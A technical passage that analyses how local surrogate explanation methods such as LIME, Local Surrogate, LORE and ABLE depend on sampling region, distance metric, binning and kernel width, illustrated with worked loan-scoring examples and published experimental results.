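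The tennis result casts some doubt on the tuning. If the search had included the default width and used this score on these instances, the tuned version could not have scored below the default. The paper says only that the researchers optimised the width for each dataset "based on performance", so LIME may be able to score better than the table shows.

The radius of the evaluation ball for the half-moons is also unclear. The text gives 0.2, but the table's caption gives 0.05. Both give 0.05 for the other four datasets. The difference matters because these scores change with the radius.

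If the radius is small, the evaluation ball around an instance may contain no boundary. The agreement score is then undefined, because it is an AUC and needs members of both classes. In their conclusion, Laugel and colleagues mention radii too small to reach the boundary as a problem for future work, but they don't report how many of their instances this affected. The table is most informative about instances close to a boundary.

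### The radius is still a free choice

Local Surrogate has no kernel width, but the analyst has to choose the radius r instead. If the analyst doubles the radius for the refused applicant from 4 to 8, the ball also includes people who earn less than 30,000 euros, whom the bank refuses even if their debts are low. The coefficients become 0.025 for income and −0.096 for debt. A reader would conclude from the smaller ball that income is irrelevant, and from the larger one that it matters about a quarter as much as debt.

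A coefficient's size can change even when its meaning doesn't. At a radius of 2, the debt coefficient is −0.424, twice its value at a radius of 4, although both balls contain the same straight piece of boundary. Where the boundary is straight, only the ratio between the coefficients gives any information about it.

Poyiadzi and colleagues list the size of the ball as an open issue. In their other 2021 paper, *Understanding surrogate explanations*, they fitted logistic regressions to a neural network's predictions on the half-moons and found that the radius strongly affected both the accuracy and the coefficients.

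*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) presents a method for choosing the radius automatically. The method draws lines from x to selected training points, finds where each line crosses the boundary, and keeps the crossing closest to x. It then samples on both sides of that crossing and fits a logistic regression for each radius on a list. It selects the radius whose coefficients point along the shortest route from x to the boundary. The radius then has a clear purpose, which is to find a short route to another class, but not every reader wants to know that route.

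### One point may not stand for the boundary

Suppose a second applicant earns 48,000 euros and has debts of 10,000 euros. She would get the loan if she either earned 2,000 euros more or owed 2,000 euros less, so two pieces of boundary are equally close. Growing Spheres returns whichever random sample is closest. With a radius of 1, one run may produce a surrogate in which only debt matters, and the next a surrogate in which only income does. Both surrogates are right about their own piece of boundary, but she cannot learn from either one that raising her income or reducing her debt would each be enough.

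Poyiadzi and colleagues raise this objection in general terms, noting that a surrogate may need boundary points in several directions. *When Should We Use Linear Explanations?* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2022) proposes a test for such cases and gives an example from the half-moons. Samples of the other class formed three clusters around an instance at (0.05, 0.29), to the left, above and to the right. A linear surrogate centred on the left cluster gave the first feature a coefficient of 0.79, and one centred on the right cluster gave it −0.53.

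The closest boundary may also surround a small pocket that no training data support. Laugel (2020) studied this risk in a doctoral thesis, *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"*, using the same part of Growing Spheres that Local Surrogate relies on. Laugel calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous region of its class connects it to a correctly classified training point. Among instances that an earlier check had flagged as at risk, only 30% of the counterfactuals Growing Spheres found were justified on the news dataset, 59% on the credit dataset and 67% on the half-moons.

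These figures do not apply to all instances, and the pockets are a real part of f's behaviour. But a surrogate centred on a pocket describes a quirk of the classifier and may miss a much larger region of the other class slightly farther away.

### Scales, categories and distant boundaries

Which boundary is nearest depends on the units of the features. Growing Spheres assumes the user has scaled all features to the same range. If the bank's applicants have incomes between 20,000 and 220,000 euros and debts between 0 and 20,000 euros, 2,000 euros of debt is 0.1 of the debt range, while 15,000 euros of income is 0.075 of the income range. For the first applicant, the nearest boundary is then at an income of 50,000 euros. With a radius of 0.05, the surrogate gives debt a coefficient of 0 and income a positive coefficient, the reverse of the result in unscaled euros.

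Sampling from a ball works poorly for categorical features. A random step might produce an applicant whose marital status is three tenths of the way from single to married, and f has no sensible output for such an applicant. Delaunay and colleagues therefore excluded Local Surrogate from their comparisons on datasets with categorical features. Their own search method, Growing Fields, perturbs numerical features according to their spread in the data. It keeps or switches each category at random, and switches become more likely as the radius grows.

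Local Surrogate's ball may not contain x. Suppose the bank approves a customer with an income of 120,000 euros and debts of 5,000 euros. Measured in thousands of euros, the nearest refusals are 70 away, at incomes just under 50,000 euros and debts just over 8,000 euros. A surrogate fitted in a ball of radius 4 around that point has coefficients of 0.106 for income and −0.106 for debt. But at her income, the bank would approve her no matter how much debt she had.

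The method also needs a decision boundary, and a model that predicts a number has none until the analyst chooses a threshold. If someone wanted to explain the bank's score rather than its decision, a threshold of 0.5 would put the first applicant's nearest boundary at debts of 8,000 euros, while a threshold of 0.36 would put it at an income of 36,000 euros. With a small enough radius, the surrogate would use only debt in the first case and only income in the second, although the score and the applicant are the same.

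### What the coefficients describe

A surrogate fitted at the boundary describes something different from one fitted around x. Laugel writes in the thesis that the coefficients of a linear surrogate give the direction of the decision boundary, and for that reason evaluates them with a classification score rather than a regression score. The coefficients are not meant to describe how the prediction changes at x.

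The first applicant could easily misread these coefficients. Each additional thousand euros of income adds 0.01 to her score, but the income coefficient of 0 might lead her to think that a higher income would leave it unchanged. Repaying one thousand euros of debt changes nothing and repaying a second gets her the loan, but the debt coefficient of −0.212 might lead her to think that each thousand brings her the same amount closer to approval.

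The case for Local Surrogate is that the applicant probably cares more about the decision than the score. A slope that describes small score changes far below the threshold is of little use to her, while the boundary shows what separates people the bank refuses from people it accepts. This is a good reason to give her a different explanation, but not to present it in the same bar chart as LIME's. Her explanation would be much easier to use if it included x_border, which Growing Spheres has already found, and the radius of the ball sampled around it.

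Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), who introduced a later boundary-based method in *ABLE*, treat the difference between the two questions as a fault in LIME. They illustrate this with an instance x far from the boundary and a surrogate that classifies every point near x correctly but runs in a different direction from the boundary. They count this as poor fidelity, but the surrogate is accurate for a reader who wants to know how the model classifies points near x.

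### LORE and samples on both sides

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) took a different route to the boundary in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. Their method, LORE, uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by repeatedly selecting, mixing and altering them. One search looks for samples with the same prediction as x and another for samples with a different prediction. They maximise these two scores respectively:

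same(z) = [f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − D(x, z)) − [z = x]

other(z) = [f(z) ≠ f(x)] + (1 − D(x, z)) − [z = x]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the distance D lies between 0 and 1. A sample therefore gains a point for having the right class and up to one more for being close to x, but loses a point if it is an exact copy of x. Both searches start from copies of x. They swap feature values between samples, replace some values with others drawn from the data, and stop after ten generations. With the paper's settings, the two searches produce 500 samples each.

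LORE fits a decision tree to these samples. Its explanation gives the rule behind x's prediction and the rules that would reverse that prediction with the fewest changes. For the first applicant, a good tree could list both ways to get the loan: debts of 8,000 euros or less, or an income of at least 50,000 euros. A single linear surrogate can't list both. Sokol and colleagues also found that a tree followed the boundary better than a linear surrogate at one point in the half-moons data, but they had chosen that point carefully to show the difference.

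Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three datasets, covering people's income, reoffending and credit, with three kinds of black box. In six of the nine combinations, LORE's tree matched the black box's class for x more often than LIME's surrogate did. The tree's agreement with the black box on the generated samples averaged 0.993 out of 1, but the tree was built from those samples, so the score is weak evidence of how well it matches the black box on new inputs nearby.

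The rules for reversing a prediction were much less reliable. When the researchers changed an instance as such a rule prescribed, the black box's prediction matched the tree's in only 59% of cases on average. LORE still did better on this measure than the four simpler sampling methods tested, the best of which reached 50%. An applicant who followed one of these rules could easily be refused a loan that the tree predicted the bank would grant.

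The paper describes LORE as "parameter-free" because users don't have to choose the length of the explanation or a precision level. The method still depends on a distance, a population size, a number of generations, and probabilities for mixing and altering samples. It also has no radius to report. Poyiadzi and colleagues credit LORE with exploring more of the boundary than Local Surrogate does, but object that it is unclear what "local" means for LORE.

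### Checking whether a linear surrogate is suitable

Delaunay and colleagues ask whether a straight line can describe the boundary near x before they report one. Their test starts from the closest sample of the other class and draws further samples around it, with a radius equal to its distance from x, so that the region reaches the instance. A linear surrogate passes if two conditions hold:

- The samples that share x's class form a single cluster, and so do the others.
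- In a balanced selection of samples, together with any real data in the region, every point's nearest neighbour belongs to its own class.

If both conditions hold, the method fits a linear surrogate and enlarges the region for as long as accuracy doesn't fall. Otherwise, it returns a rule or a small decision tree, along with one counterfactual for each cluster of the other class. In the half-moons example, the reader would see all three clusters instead of one arbitrary slope.

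The researchers tried the test on twelve datasets and five types of classifier, with 100 instances for each combination. Linear surrogates that passed were 0.124 more accurate on average than those that failed. Almost every instance failed on a blood-donation dataset, while at least 84% passed with every classifier on the Titanic passenger data. On the Adult census data, the failure rate ranged from 25% to 65% depending on the classifier.

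Passing the test does not guarantee that a surrogate is faithful. With one classifier on the Adult data, the surrogates that passed agreed with the black box on only 33% of samples, less than the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. The test can also be too strict. On a mortality dataset it rejected every instance, yet the rejected surrogates for a neural network had an accuracy of 1.000. The test result is useful as a warning, but the reader also needs the surrogate's accuracy.

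### ABLE and pairs across the boundary

Khadka and colleagues replace the single boundary point with many pairs of points. Their method, ABLE, first adds noise to x to create 150 neighbours within a radius of 0.2. For each neighbour, it runs an adversarial attack, which searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction, and then attacks the resulting point to flip the prediction back. The two new points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. The surrogate is a logistic regression fitted to all 150 pairs.

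They tested four versions of ABLE, each with a different attack, on 18 neural networks trained on six datasets. Three of the attacks use the network's gradients (the slopes of its internal calculations), so those versions are not model-agnostic. Only the version that uses the HopSkipJump attack works by queries alone. The other methods in the table are LIME and three of its variants. Fidelity is R², which is 1 when the surrogate's probabilities match the network's exactly. Stability is the overlap between the top five features before and after a small change to x.

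| Method | Needs gradients | Average fidelity | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE with PGD | Yes | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE with etDeepFool | Yes | 0.898 | 0.928 |
| ABLE with FGSM | Yes | 0.880 | 0.932 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump | No | 0.831 | 0.901 |
| CALIME | No | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| USLIME | No | 0.516 | 0.880 |
| GLIME | No | 0.502 | 0.903 |
| LIME | No | 0.502 | 0.878 |

A version of ABLE had the highest fidelity for 16 of the 18 networks. The query-only version beat all four competitors for 12 of them, but it took between 2 and 4 seconds per explanation, while LIME took at most 0.21. The paper describes every version of ABLE as more stable than the competitors on average, but GLIME's average stability of 0.903 is slightly higher than the query-only version's 0.901.

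The fidelity scores are hard to compare because Khadka and colleagues evaluated each method on its own kind of neighbourhood. They measured how well ABLE matched the network within a small radius of x, and how well LIME matched it on samples drawn by LIME's procedure. Part of ABLE's lead may therefore come from an easier test. The paper also does not explain the surprising result that a surrogate fitted only to class labels at the boundary matches probabilities around x so closely.

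The comparison leaves out Local Surrogate, the older method closest to ABLE in purpose, so the results do not show whether the pairs improve on a simple ball around the boundary. The pairs reduce the dependence on one boundary point, since each neighbour yields its own. But all the neighbours start within 0.2 of x, so if a second piece of the boundary lies slightly farther away, most or all of the pairs may still land on the first.

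## How distance is measured: units, bins and binary features

Wherever a method draws its samples, it usually needs a rule for how far each one lies from the instance. For numerical features, the common choices are Euclidean distance, which is the length of a straight line, and Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each feature. Both combine differences in separate features, so both need a rule for how large a difference in one feature equals a given difference in another. In his chapter *LIME*, Molnar asks whether one unit of distance means the same for two different features, and warns that the distances may not be comparable at all.

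The refused loan applicant has an income of 35,000 euros and debts of 10,000 euros. One variant of her differs only in earning 39,000 euros, and another only in owing 12,000 euros. In euros, the first variant is twice as far from her as the second. If the bank stores income in thousands of euros and debts in single euros, the distances become 4 and 2,000, and the first variant is almost identical to her by comparison. An analyst could instead divide each feature by its standard deviation, which measures its spread in the data. With standard deviations of 25,000 euros for income and 5,000 euros for debts, the distances are 0.16 and 0.4, so the second variant is two and a half times as far away as the first.

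In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper recommends that LIME always rescale the features, because otherwise those with the largest numbers dominate the distance. Kopper writes that the Python and R versions both do so, but the source code of the R package, lime, rescales columns of decimal numbers and skips columns of whole numbers, which might well include a bank's record of incomes in euros. The omission affects users who have switched off the bins and replaced the package's default distance.

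Rescaling features does not account for correlations between them. Suppose income and monthly rent have a correlation of 0.9. One variant of an applicant is a standard deviation higher in both, which is a common combination. Another is a standard deviation higher in income and a standard deviation lower in rent, which is rare. The Euclidean distance is 1.41 for both variants. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account, is 1.03 for the first and 4.47 for the second. Correlation also affects how a linear surrogate can be interpreted. Sokol and colleagues advise reading its coefficients as importances only if the features share a range and are "reasonably" independent.

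### Numbers and categories in one distance

Categories such as marital status have no natural differences to add up. The Hamming distance simply counts the features whose values differ. For a mixture of numbers and categories, a common choice is Gower's distance, which *Statistical Jump Model for Mixed-Type Data with Missing Data Imputation* (2024) writes out. With equal weights, it is:

D = (1/d) · Σ d_j

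For a numeric feature, d_j is the difference between the two values divided by the feature's range in the data. For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. A change of marital status therefore counts as much as a change in income from the lowest in the dataset to the highest.

Suppose the bank also records marital status, and its applicants' incomes range from 20,000 to 220,000 euros. One variant of the applicant earns 40,000 euros more, and another differs only in marital status. Their Gower distances from her are 0.07 and 0.33, so the second is five times as far away. With the bins switched off in the Python version, LIME divides each numeric feature by its standard deviation and counts a category mismatch as 1. The distances are then 1.6 and 1, so the first variant is farther away.

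Another mixed distance, which Kopper attributes to Huang, has an explicit exchange rate, λ:

D = Euclidean distance on the numbers + λ · Hamming distance on the categories

Huang recommends setting λ to the average standard deviation of the numerical features, which is 1 after rescaling. For the two variants above, any λ over 1.6 makes the change in marital status the larger of the two. *Mixed-type Distance Shrinkage and Selection for Clustering via Kernel Metric Learning* (2023) describes Huang's distance with the Euclidean part squared, which would raise that threshold to 2.56.

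*Unbiased mixed variables distance* (2024) describes Gower's distance as known to be biased towards categorical variables, and argues that a variable's type and scale should not affect how much it contributes to the distance. As a unit, the range is also sensitive to outliers. If one applicant with an income of 1,020,000 euros joined the dataset, the measured income differences between all other applicants would shrink to a fifth of their former size. Researchers have not settled on a replacement. *ElliCE* (2026), a paper on counterfactuals, still treats the weights on category changes as optional.

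### Gower distance without a kernel

The R package uses Gower's distance, D, by default. Its source code computes the weight as 1 − D^q, where q is a setting called `gower_pow` that equals 1 by default. The package uses a kernel only for other distances, so the kernel width has no effect with Gower's distance, although the function still accepts one.

These weights differ little between near and far samples. Suppose a dataset has ten numerical features, each spread evenly over its range, and the instance lies in the middle of every range. The distance to a random sample averages 0.25 and varies little because it is an average over ten features. About 95% of the samples get a weight between 0.66 and 0.84, so the surrogate is close to an unweighted fit to the whole dataset.

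Changing q doesn't help much. Values above 1 make the weights even more similar, and at q = 5 nearly every sample has a weight above 0.99. Values below 1 increase the differences, but no positive q can give the nearer of the two samples at the ends of that 95% range more than 1.7 times the weight of the farther one. With a kernel, the analyst can make this ratio as large as they like by reducing the width.

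Kopper showed the effect on simulated data in which the slope of one feature was −4, then 3, then −3 as the feature increased. LIME came close to the true local slope with Euclidean distance and a suitable kernel width, but not with Gower's distance. Kopper concluded that LIME with Gower's distance "acts as a global surrogate". The test covers one simulated model, but the weights above suggest that the problem is general.

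Kopper described the package as it stood in July 2019. According to lime's changelog, Gower's distance became the default in version 0.4, and version 0.5.0 added `gower_pow`. The changelog lists no kernel for Gower's distance up to version 0.5.4, and the lime manual still gives the same defaults. A second R package, iml, also uses Gower's distance by default for its local surrogates.

### A new metric with the old width

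A kernel width has meaning only in the units of the distance it is used with. Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023), in *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*, tested what happens when a user changes one but not the other. They used LIME's default bins, which make every feature a one or a zero. If two points differ in k features, the Manhattan and Hamming distances between them are both k, and the Euclidean distance is √k.

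They trained a random forest on a breast cancer dataset with 569 records and 30 features, then ran LIME repeatedly on the held-out tenth of the records. Stability in the table is the overlap between the coefficients' confidence intervals across runs, with a maximum of 100. The last column shows how many places a feature moved on average in the ranking of all 30, compared with the Euclidean version.

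| Distance | Kernel width | Stability | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.75√d (the default) | 99.39 | – |
| Manhattan | 0.75√d | 9.48 | 8.69 |
| Manhattan | 0.75d | 99.35 | 0.19 |

The second row shows the result of changing only LIME's `distance_metric` setting. With 30 features and four bins each, a typical sample differs from the instance in 22 or 23 features. LIME's default kernel gives such a sample a weight of about 0.5 under the Euclidean distance but about 0.0000003 under the Manhattan distance, which explains the collapse. LIME includes the instance itself among its 5,000 samples, and under the Manhattan distance the instance alone would carry more than 90% of the total weight. The few samples that happen to share many of its bins would supply most of the rest, and these samples change from run to run.

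Barrera-Vicent and colleagues conclude that Euclidean and Manhattan distances perform similarly once the width fits the metric. That holds for binary features, where the Manhattan distance is the square of the Euclidean distance, so both put the samples in the same order. On the original numbers, the two distances can order samples differently, and the experiment did not cover that case.

### A near point across a bin edge

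LIME's default bins avoid the problem of units, because the distance depends only on k, the number of features whose bin differs from the instance's. Garreau and von Luxburg write the weight of a sample as:

π(z) = exp(−k/(2σ²))

They give the default width as √(0.75d), while the LIME documentation gives 0.75√d, but the difference does not affect their results for linear models.

Binning ignores where a value falls within its bin. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10, so that its quartile bins meet at −5, 0 and 5, and the instance has the value 0.1. A sample at 4.9 is in the same bin, so its distance counts as zero. A sample at −0.1 is in the next bin and counts as being as far away as one at −10.

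The bins also change what the coefficient measures. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, as the number of samples grows, LIME's coefficients settle on values that they can calculate. For a linear f, the coefficient of feature j is:

β_j = a_j · (mean of x's own bin − average of the other bins' means)

The slope of f in feature j is a_j, and each bin's mean is taken over LIME's samples in that bin. In the example, the four bin means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An instance at 0.1 falls in the bin with mean 2.5, and the other three means average −0.83, so the coefficient is a · (2.5 + 0.83) = 3.33a. For an instance at −0.1, it is −3.33a. The two instances are almost identical and f has the same slope at both, but their coefficients have opposite signs.

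With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. Both instances now fall in the middle bin, whose mean equals the average of the others, so both coefficients are 0 however large the slope is. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a linear model of ten features, each spread evenly from −10 to 10. They ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 samples. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins, but all were close to zero with five. In further tests with 10 and 20 features, the formula matched LIME's average output.

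LIME uses quartile bins by default rather than five bins, but quartile bins can produce the same result when the data are skewed, as incomes usually are. Suppose the bank's four income bins are divided at 34,000, 43,000 and 55,000 euros, and LIME's samples have the averages below. The bank adds 0.01 to the score for every thousand euros, at every income level.

| Income bin (euros) | Average income in the bin | LIME's coefficient |
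|---|---|---|
| Up to 34,000 | 28,000 | −0.253 |
| 34,000 to 43,000 | 40,000 | −0.093 |
| 43,000 to 55,000 | 47,000 | 0 |
| Over 55,000 | 73,000 | +0.347 |

Someone who earns 44,000 euros would see a coefficient of 0 and might conclude that the bank ignores income. The refused applicant, at 35,000 euros, would see −0.093 and might conclude that earning more would hurt her. If she got a raise small enough to keep her in the same bin and asked for a new explanation, her score would be higher but the coefficient would be the same.

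Each figure in the table, like the debt coefficient of −0.067, correctly compares one bin with the other three. People in the applicant's income bin score 0.093 lower than people in the other three, all else being equal. LIME labels each bar with its bin, such as "34,000 < income ≤ 43,000", which describes the comparison fairly. Readers misinterpret the figure when they drop the range and say that income has a negative effect.

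LIME's coefficients can also mislead readers who compare features. For a linear model, the coefficient is proportional to the slope, which Garreau and von Luxburg call a desirable property, but the multiplier differs between features and depends on the bin. In the evenly spread example with four bins, the multiplier is 10 for an instance in the top bin and 3.33 for one in the bin below. A feature with a slope of 1 would therefore rank above a feature with a slope of 2.9 if the instance were in the top bin for the first and the next bin down for the second.

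When f is linear, trying several kernel widths, the check Molnar recommends, won't show an analyst that the coefficients are not slopes. The width cancels out of the formula, so the coefficients would agree at every width and seem trustworthy. For other models, a new width can even reverse a coefficient's sign.

### Trees and distant bumps

For models that are not linear, the same comparison can give a feature credit for something that happens far away. With a very wide kernel, all samples count equally, and Garreau and von Luxburg's general result is:

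β_j = (p/(p − 1)) · (average of f over samples in x's bin for feature j − average of f over all samples)

The number of bins per feature is p. The right-hand side is the average output for samples inside the bin minus the average for samples outside it. Samples inside the bin match the instance in feature j but can have any values in the other features.

The consequence is clearest in decision trees, because they divide the inputs into boxes and give every input in a box the same output. Suppose a lender's tree gives a score of 1 to customers in both the second age bin and the top savings bin, and 0 to everyone else. A customer in the second age bin with very low savings scores 0, and with those savings she would at any age. Under LIME's default settings with these two features, the formula gives her age a coefficient of +0.219 and her savings −0.114. For a customer who scores 1, both coefficients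 are +0.342.

The first customer's age coefficient is nearly two thirds as large as the second customer's, although the model's output is constant around her. The samples that receive the point differ from her in only one bin, so LIME treats them as near, even if their savings are hundreds of times larger than hers. Garreau and von Luxburg call such coefficients artifacts. They produced one by training a tree on a function with a single bump and explaining three instances. Two were far from the bump but shared its bin for the first feature, and that feature's coefficient stayed high for both.

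They point out that the artifacts are less visible with many features, because an instance is less likely to line up with a bump. They also expect local variation to matter more in complicated models. The first argument is weaker for trees that use few features in each box. If the lender's table had ten features and the tree still used only age and savings, the age coefficients would be 0.244 for the first customer and 0.267 for the second, which are even harder to tell apart. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest basing the distance on more than the ones and zeros, which may reduce the problem.

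### The case for bins

The 2020 analysis supports several advantages of bins. A statement like "savings below 2,000 euros lowered the score" is easier to understand than a coefficient per standard deviation. It also matches how people often think about such cases, in terms of low and high values.

The explanations are stable within a box, the set of inputs that share all their bins. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a model on wine data, explained one instance, and then explained others from the same box. The explanations were indistinguishable apart from sampling noise. A user who recomputes an explanation after a small correction to the data will usually get the same one, unless the correction moves a value into another bin.

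LIME also handles simple models sensibly in some respects. If f is a sum of functions of individual features, each feature's coefficient depends only on its own function. The explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so the explanation of a random forest follows from those of its trees. Garreau and von Luxburg's result on unused features also held in a second wine experiment. They left six features out of the model, and LIME's coefficients for all six were zero apart from noise.

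If LIME is meant to compare ranges, as Sokol and colleagues hold, the negative coefficient for the applicant's income is not a fault.

This defence works for a reader who wants to compare ranges, but it doesn't justify reading binned coefficients as local slopes. Steadiness within a box is also weak evidence of accuracy, because LIME doesn't use the instance's position in the box. Two applicants with incomes of 34,500 and 42,500 euros and the same debts have scores that differ by 0.08, but the surrogate predicts the same score for both, so it must be wrong for at least one. Narrower bins reduce this error, and LIME offers ten bins per feature as an alternative to four, but each added bin edge is another place where an explanation can jump.

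### What changes when the bins are off

Kopper strongly recommends switching the bins off. In the Python version, the distance then becomes the Euclidean distance between rescaled features, so a sample just across a former bin edge counts as near. The surrogate also uses the rescaled features, so its coefficient is the change in the output per standard deviation of the feature. Categorical features are still coded as ones and zeros.

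For a linear f, the coefficient then has the same sign as the slope and the same value for every instance. The applicant's income coefficient would be 0.25, which is the slope of 0.01 per thousand euros multiplied by the standard deviation of 25 thousand euros. She would need the standard deviation to convert the coefficient back into a slope, but a bar chart of the coefficients doesn't include it.

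The R package fits its surrogate to the original numbers, so its coefficient is per unit of the feature. According to its changelog, though, the plots for regression models multiply that coefficient by the instance's value when binning is turned off. Kopper prefers this product, arguing that it is as easy to interpret as a bin. But the product's sign depends on where zero lies, so a feature with a positive slope gets a negative bar whenever its value is below zero.

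The versions therefore give quite different numbers for the same simple model. For a linear f with slope a and a feature spread evenly from −10 to 10, they are:

| Version | What the number measures | At x = 0.1 | At x = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, four bins (default) | Own bin against the others | 3.33a | −3.33a |
| Python, five bins | Own bin against the others | 0 | 0 |
| Python, no bins | Change per standard deviation | 5.77a | 5.77a |
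| R, no bins, coefficient | Change per unit | a | a |
| R, no bins, regression plot | Slope times value | 0.1a | −0.1a |

Switching the bins off reconnects the coefficient to the slope only if the model is close to linear over the whole area the kernel covers. The earlier *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) kept the bins for the surrogate but weighted the samples by their true Euclidean distance from the instance. For a linear f, the coefficients were again proportional to the slopes, but the kernel width did not cancel out, and a poor choice of width could make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

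## How wide the neighbourhood is

An analyst who has chosen where to draw samples and how to measure distance still has to choose the kernel width, σ. Unless the black box is linear, a feature's coefficient for the same instance can be positive at one width and negative at another.

### The coefficient is an average of slopes

The effect of the width is easiest to work out for a single numerical feature with the bins switched off. LIME then draws samples from a normal distribution with the data's mean, m, and variance, s², and gives each sample the weight exp(−(z − x)²/(2σ²)). The distribution and the kernel are both bell curves, and their product is a third bell curve with centre c and variance v:

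c = (s²·x + σ²·m) / (s² + σ²)

v = s²·σ² / (s² + σ²)

With enough samples, LIME's weighted line has the same slope as an ordinary least-squares line through points Z drawn from the third curve. That slope is the covariance of Z and f(Z), divided by v. By Stein's lemma, a standard result about normal distributions, the covariance equals v times the average of f′(Z), where f′ is the slope of f. (The lemma follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of the curve's density at z is −(z − c)/v times the density.) The two v's cancel:

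slope of g = average of f′(Z)

The surrogate's slope is therefore the black box's average slope over the neighbourhood, and σ determines where that neighbourhood lies and how wide it is. With several features, the same holds for each one, because LIME draws them independently.

Take f(x) = x³ − 3x, whose slope is 3x² − 3. The function falls between −1 and 1 and rises everywhere else. At x = 0 its slope is −3. If the data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, the surrogate's slope at x = 0 is 3v − 3:

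| Kernel width σ | Variance v of the neighbourhood | Surrogate's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | −2.29 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| 1.5 (LIME's default here) | 1.44 | +1.32 |
| 2 | 2.00 | +3.00 |
| Infinite (no weighting) | 4.00 | +9.00 |

The sign changes at a width of 1.15. At the default width, a reader would conclude that raising x raises the output, but any increase of less than 1.73 lowers it.

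An analyst who compares only a very narrow kernel and an unweighted fit may wrongly conclude that the width doesn't matter. At x = 2, where the true slope is 9, the narrow kernel gives nearly 9 and the unweighted fit gives 9 by coincidence. A kernel of width 2 gives a slope of 6, partly because the neighbourhood is centred at 1, halfway between the instance and the data's mean.

### What the default width is, and what it does

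Published descriptions of LIME's default width for tables disagree. LIME's Python source code sets the width σ to 0.75√d, where d is the number of columns, and uses the kernel exp(−D²/(2σ²)). Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75d). Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, give 0.75 and complain that it comes "with no further explanation". Kopper gives √d for the R package, but the package's code, in *R/a_dataframe.R*, also uses 0.75√d.

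For a table with 16 columns, the code gives a width of 3, while the three other descriptions give 3.46, 0.75 and 4. The difference between 3 and 4 is modest, but with a width of 0.75 a typical sample would have a weight of less than a millionth. Anyone who repeats an experiment "at LIME's default" needs to check which width the original researchers used.

Software built on LIME can also change the default. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* wraps LIME's tabular explainer and sets the width to 25 for any number of columns. With 16 standardised columns, a typical sample then has a weight of 0.99, so the weighting has almost no effect. The LIME documentation gives 25 as the default for text, where distance is measured differently.

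The factor √d compensates for distances growing with the number of features. With a fixed width, almost every sample would have a negligible weight in a table with many features. If the features are standardised and the instance is average in all of them, the squared distance to a sample averages d. A sample at that distance has the weight exp(−d/(2 · 0.5625d)) = 0.41, whatever d is.

As d grows, though, the samples become almost equally distant. The squared distance has a standard deviation of √(2d), which equals its average when d = 2 but is only 14% of it when d = 100. Samples within one standard deviation of the average therefore have weights from 1 down to 0.17 with two features, but only from 0.47 to 0.36 with 100, so the weights hardly separate near samples from far ones in the second case.

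The formulas for c and v show the consequence for each feature. For the Python version with binning turned off, the table below gives the neighbourhood's standard deviation as a multiple of the dataset's. The last column gives the neighbourhood's centre for an instance two standard deviations above the feature's average.

| Number of features | Default width | Spread of the neighbourhood | Centre, for an instance at 2 |
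|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 7.50 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

With 100 features, the "local" neighbourhood of a very unusual person is practically the whole dataset, and its centre is the average person. Setting `sample_around_instance` moves the centre to the instance but does not change the spread.

The default width depends on the number of columns, so adding columns that the model doesn't use can also change the explanation. The score of the second lender's new customer at x3 = −1 doesn't depend on her repayment record, but 32% of the weight lay on samples whose scores do. If the lender added 97 unused columns, that share would rise to 49%, and her repayment record would get a larger coefficient even though nothing about her or the scoring rule had changed.

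### Experiments in which the width changes the answer

Kopper tested widths on simulated data, where the right answer is known. In the simplest test, one feature had a wave-shaped effect on the target, a second feature was pure noise, and the black box was a random forest. Around one instance, a line with a slope of −4.5 described the forest well. LIME found that line at a width of 0.08, but at a width of 2 the slope it found averaged +0.64. Widths of 0.5 and above gave lines that followed the overall trend. LIME's default for two features, 1.06, falls in that range.

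A further test used three features, one with a slope of 5 up to a certain value and 0 beyond it. Kopper used LIME to explain a flexible regression model that could reproduce this shape. LIME came close to the true local slope only at widths between about 0.1 and 0.7, and the upper limit varied between instances. At larger widths the coefficient drifted towards 2.5, the average slope over the whole range. This matches the averaging formula, under which the coefficient should be 5 times the share of the neighbourhood that lies below the bend. The default width for three features is 1.30, well above the range that worked.

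When the slope changed twice instead of once, the range of good widths became much narrower. When the relationship was a plane, which needs no local explanation, every width worked except very small ones. Analysts therefore have the least room for error on the complicated models that LIME is meant to explain.

LIME's default bins do not prevent such reversals. Suppose a lender's model uses age and savings. For people in a certain customer's savings bin, being in her age bin lowers the score by 0.1, and for everyone else it raises the score by 0.1. LIME's age coefficient is a weighted average of the two effects. The share of the weight on her own savings bin is:

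q = 1 / (1 + 3·exp(−1/(2σ²)))

At the default width, q is 0.34 and the coefficient is +0.03. At a width of 0.5, q is 0.71 and the coefficient is −0.04. The negative sign is correct for someone with her savings. Garreau and von Luxburg found a similar reversal on real data, where a coefficient changed sign as they varied the width in binned LIME on a wine dataset.

Amoukou and Brunel found that halving the width of LIME's neighbourhood changed the sign of one coefficient in five. They trained a random forest on a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants with 20 features and ran LIME on the held-out fifth of the applicants. The larger width was the median distance between pairs of data points, a common rule of thumb.

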